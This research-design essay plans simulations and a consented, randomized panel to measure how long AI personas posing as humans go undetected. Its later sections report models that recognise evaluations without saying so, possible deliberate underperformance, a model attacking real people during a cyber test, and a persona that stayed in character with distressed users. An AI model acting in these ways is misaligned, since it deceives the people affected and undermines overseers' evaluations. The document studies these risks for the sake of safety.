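For the simulation, a tester writes a calendar of events in advance. Joanne Pruitt's would include Denise's biopsy on day 30, the Dayton storm on day 47 and Carol's invitation to coffee on day 66. Scripted contacts send the messages about these events, and language models supply the small talk in between, much as Chen and colleagues used simulated users to test memory systems. At several points the tester questions a copy of the system, so that the questions don't affect the rest of the run. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did something similar with their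 long dialogues. Kim and colleagues' chained questions would work well here. A 90-day relationship at 20 messages a day needs 1,800 replies, which take about five hours at ten seconds each.

Failing the simulation is more informative than passing it. A system that tells Walt about Denise's biopsy would probably make the same mistake with real people, so there is little reason to test it on a panel. Passing only shows that a system's memory and consistency can handle the events the tester thought of.

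The panel meets on a closed forum or messaging app. Its members learn from the consent form that some partners may be AI, a warning that participants in the seven-day study did not get. The warning should make panel members more suspicious than ordinary forum members, so their hazard is probably higher. But they have no money at stake and know that a research team is looking after them, which could make them less careful. The panel's hazard is therefore an estimate for forewarned volunteers, and nobody knows how to convert it into an estimate for Walt.

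For the audit, investigators use unlabelled account histories to classify each account as AI or human. The idea builds on the reveal at the end of the seven-day study and on Rivera Soto and colleagues' work with pooled texts. Giving separate groups one week, four weeks or all 12 weeks of each history would show how quickly evidence accumulates. If investigators don't know how many accounts are AI, one who guesses would classify at least 15 out of 20 correctly only about 2% of the time.

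### Three kinds of partner

The panel needs a human arm, an AI arm and a mixed arm, with participants assigned at random. All three use the same set of invented personas.

Partners in the human arm play these personas, because an operator without AI would have to hire people to play them. A few other people should take part as themselves, to measure how often panel members accuse a real person of being an AI. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), an experiment with undisclosed AI teammates, included all-human groups for comparison and gave every member a neutral display name.

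In the AI arm, the system writes and sends every message. In the mixed arm, a worker can edit a message, replace it or take over the conversation, while the software logs who wrote what and how long the worker spent. If the mixed arm does no better than the AI arm, the worker adds nothing in text conversations. If it does much better, the log shows when a person was needed.

Reply speed should be similar across the arms unless the researchers want to study it. Wellyanto and colleagues slowed their AI's replies to about 25 seconds, close to the human median of 26, and none of the six people who suspected an AI gave speed as a reason.

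Someone also has to read the conversations for safety, which could turn the AI arm into a mix of AI and human, as the review of every comment did in the Zurich experiment. Safety reviewers on the panel should be able to stop a conversation in any arm but not rewrite a message. A stopped relationship counts only up to the day it stopped.

### What to record, and when to ask about suspicion

For each relationship, the researchers should record:

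- the date of any exposure, who made it and what prompted it
- the reason a contact stopped replying, in the contact's own words
- the contradiction score and memory errors
- trust, and whether the contact agreed to a harmless request
- requests for a call, photo or meeting, and whether the relationship continued after a refusal
- the minutes of human work

Researchers also need to define what counts as exposing the AI before the panel starts. They could give participants a "Report a problem" button with several options, such as rudeness, a technical fault and "my partner isn't who they claim to be". Each report would have a date, and the list doesn't single out AI.

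Asking about suspicion is harder, because asking people every week whether their partner is human would keep reminding them that it might not be. Even harmless questions can change what they measure. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell over a week even among people who had no chatbot, and the researchers suspected that participants saw the daily check-ins as caring.

One solution is to ask each person only once, at a random time. In a panel of 120, the researchers could choose ten people each week, ask them about their partners and count their relationships only up to that week. This would show how suspicion changes over 12 weeks without repeatedly prompting anyone. However, it would lose data, because the people questioned in week 2 would provide none for week 9. To lose less, the researchers could question only a small separate group this way and wait until the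 end to question everyone else.

Researchers should first ask panel members what they think the purpose of the test was. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) ended an experiment with an open question of this kind. A panel member who answers "to see if we'd spot the bots" has raised the subject unprompted. The researchers should then ask how likely each partner is to be an AI, and reveal anything only after that.

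### How many people, and for how long

If 25 people each talk to a persona for 12 weeks, the panel produces 300 relationship-weeks. If nobody exposes the persona, the 95% upper limit on a constant weekly hazard, h, follows from the same calculation as for the seven-day study:

(1 − h)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives h = 0.99%, or about 1%. Dividing three by the number of relationship-weeks gives a quick approximation. At a hazard of 1% per week, 89% of relationships would remain unexposed after 12 weeks, so the persona would be very durable even at the upper limit. One exposure in the 300 relationship-weeks would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%.

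The calculation assumes a constant hazard. Only 25 people complete week 9, so the data for that week alone can't rule out a jump in the hazard to as much as 11%. To bring the limit for a single week below 1%, 299 people would have to complete that week without an exposure.

Comparing two arms also takes more people than setting a limit for one. If contacts expose 2% of human partners and 5% of AI partners each week, as in the worked cost example, 22% of relationships with human partners and 46% of those with AI partners would end in exposure within 12 weeks. A study would need about 58 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or about 174 in total for three arms.

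**Relationships that share a persona are not independent.** If Joanne's instructions contain a mistake about her family, every contact may run into it. If the model's provider has an outage, all her contacts get odd replies on the same evening. If two contacts compare notes, one person's doubts spread to the other. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, two AI personas served all 22 participants, a software engineer from Mumbai for the women and a social media consultant from Delhi for the men, so the study provides much less evidence about AI personas in general than it would have with 22 separate personas.

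Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Here m is the number of people per persona, and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, the same 300 relationship-weeks without an exposure give different limits:

| Personas | People per persona | Equivalent independent weeks | Upper limit on weekly hazard |
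|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 25 | 88 | 3.3% |

This correction is rough, and no study has measured ρ for impersonation. The same problem affects the human arm if a few workers each talk to many people. Using many personas and many workers is safer than relying on the formula.

### What month-long chatbot trials show about size and cost

Researchers have already run trials of this length with chatbots that users knew were AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI and MIT asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) describes another in which people talked to a version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday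 for four weeks.

| | OpenAI and MIT | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 2,539 | 2,028 |
| Finished | 981 (39%) | 1,820 (90%) |
| Pay | $100 for completing the study | £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completed weeks |
| Missed sessions | Three missed days in a row led to exclusion | One a week allowed |

The rules and payments probably explain part of the gap in retention. OpenAI and MIT also excluded people who answered a survey late, sent too few messages or used the wrong version of the chatbot, so some of the missing 61% were still chatting. If each trial had kept losing people at the same rate for 12 weeks, about 72% of Kirk and colleagues' participants would have reached the end, but only 6% of OpenAI and MIT's. To have 25 people in week 12, a panel would need to enrol 35 people at Kirk and colleagues' rate and more than 430 at OpenAI and MIT's. A survival analysis can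 still use the weeks people complete before they leave.

Longer studies are smaller or have less contact with participants. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes how Skjuve and colleagues followed 28 new users of the companion app Replika for 12 weeks, surveying them every two weeks, which makes the study about the size of the 300-week example. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users (37%) answered a second survey about a year after the first, and the researchers had to correct statistically for those who did not.

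Paying 174 panel members for 12 weeks would cost about $52,000 at OpenAI and MIT's rate of $25 per person per week. Staffing the human arm may well cost more. If its 58 participants each chat for 15 minutes a day, as in the seven-day study, their human partners will spend a combined 14.5 hours a day chatting, seven days a week, which is full-time work for two and a half people. Having each partner handle several chats at once would cost less and be closer to how scam workers operate.

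### What compressed time leaves out

A simulation can compress three months into a few days. This works well for testing memory and consistency because a model's only information about the passage of time comes from the dates its scaffold supplies. But the simulated clock has to control the whole scaffold. For example, a simulation of the agent in the seven-day study would have to run its morning maintenance 90 times, or it would test a different system.

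Attachment is harder to measure in a shorter test. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which people had only one session with the AI. They told participants in both trials that the servers were about to shut down and that they could spend extra time saying goodbye. After a month, 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session. Warmer models led to more goodbyes only in the month-long trial. In the first session of that trial, people rated warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was four points. A test that ended on the first day would have missed the attachment and overestimated how engaging a warm persona remains.

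These results don't show that calendar time itself matters, because the month-long group also had about 20 times as many sessions, and Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the two trials. A direct test would give three groups the same number of messages with the same persona, spread over a weekend, three weeks or 12 weeks. If trust and exposure were the same in all three groups, testers could use the short version. If they differed, Brunet would be right that a long duration and a large number of messages are separate tests.

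A simulation also lacks real events. The tester has to write in any storm, while a real panel brings unplanned local news, illnesses and family quarrels.

A real operator may also have to change models in the middle of a relationship. Wellyanto and colleagues built their AI on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has since been retired, so even they can't repeat their experiment. Contacts may notice such a change. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a review of research on chatbots and loneliness, cites Replika users who felt intense loss when the company abruptly altered their companion. A panel could keep one fixed version for most relationships and switch the others to a newer model on a preset date in week 6. Comparing the two groups would show whether the switch raises the hazard.

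### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and the simulation is easier to recognise than a conversation with a person. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A model's written output is therefore an unreliable sign of whether it has noticed the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that all of them internally distinguished evaluation from ordinary use, but testers can check for this only if they have access to a model's internals.

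A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when they stated in their reasoning that they were being tested. Even so, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

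Recognising a test probably changes a model's willingness to impersonate a human more than it changes its memory. A model that suspects a test may admit to being an AI because it thinks someone is checking, or play along because it thinks no real person is being deceived. Suspicion can't help it recall a biopsy that its scaffold failed to supply, although it could deliberately perform below its ability. Testers can check for such effects by inserting real panel members' messages, with their consent, into a simulated conversation. If the persona answers these differently from similar messages written by a model, the simulation is a poor guide to its behaviour with people.

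Using real people doesn't remove the problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its task during a cyber evaluation. In replications, the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. A persona on the panel might likewise treat a lonely participant as simulated.

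After the incident, the UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted its agents' internet access and began monitoring runs in real time, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A panel should apply similar limits and let the system message only people who have enrolled.

### Safeguards on or off

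Because nobody gets hurt in the simulation, evaluators can test the system with safeguards on to measure its willingness to impersonate a human, and with them off to measure its capability. The difference may be small, because an operator's instruction is often enough to stop a model from disclosing that it is an AI.

For the panel, researchers should switch off only the model's tendency to admit to being an AI, since that would end the impersonation. Its safeguards on self-harm, sexual content and money should stay on. But Claude stayed in persona with some distressed users of the dating apps, so a separate monitor, with a person on call, must be able to interrupt the persona.

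### Consent, stop rules and the last day

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) recruited volunteers for a separate trial instead of experimenting on ordinary users, partly because OpenAI's researchers believed that people should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and opt in to them. A study with a hidden persona can meet the same standard if people agree to the general situation first and learn the details later. Before joining, panel members should know that some partners may be AI, that partners may use invented identities, that researchers will read the chats, and that the study has a fixed end date. The researchers withhold only which partners are AI and which are human.

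*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* offers a model for the disclosure. Its participants did not know at first which conversational strategies the chatbot followed. Interviewers heard their accounts before revealing the strategies in stages, and then explained the whole design. Participants could withdraw their data or keep a copy. Following the same order with the panel would keep the disclosure from influencing members' answers about suspicion.

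The seven-day study's distress screening, keyword alerts and twice-daily reviews would suit a longer test. Fang and colleagues also watched for extreme daily use, though they found none, and listed mental health resources in every survey. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the session and alerted the team. Participants pressed it only for technical problems.

A twelve-week test also needs a rule for ending relationships when participants become too attached, such as an early debriefing for anyone who reports strong distress at the thought of losing a partner. The most attached people are probably the least likely to expose a persona, so removing them makes the persona look easier to detect than it is. The researchers should accept that bias and report how many relationships they stopped.

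The end of the test can hurt participants whatever rules it follows. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. They had always known they were talking to an AI, whereas someone on the panel would lose a friend and learn the same day that the friend had never existed. A person should therefore debrief each participant in conversation and call again some weeks later. The participant should decide whether to exchange a few last messages with the persona, now openly an AI, because a goodbye can also hurt. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version of the AI in the trial, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% for the other versions.
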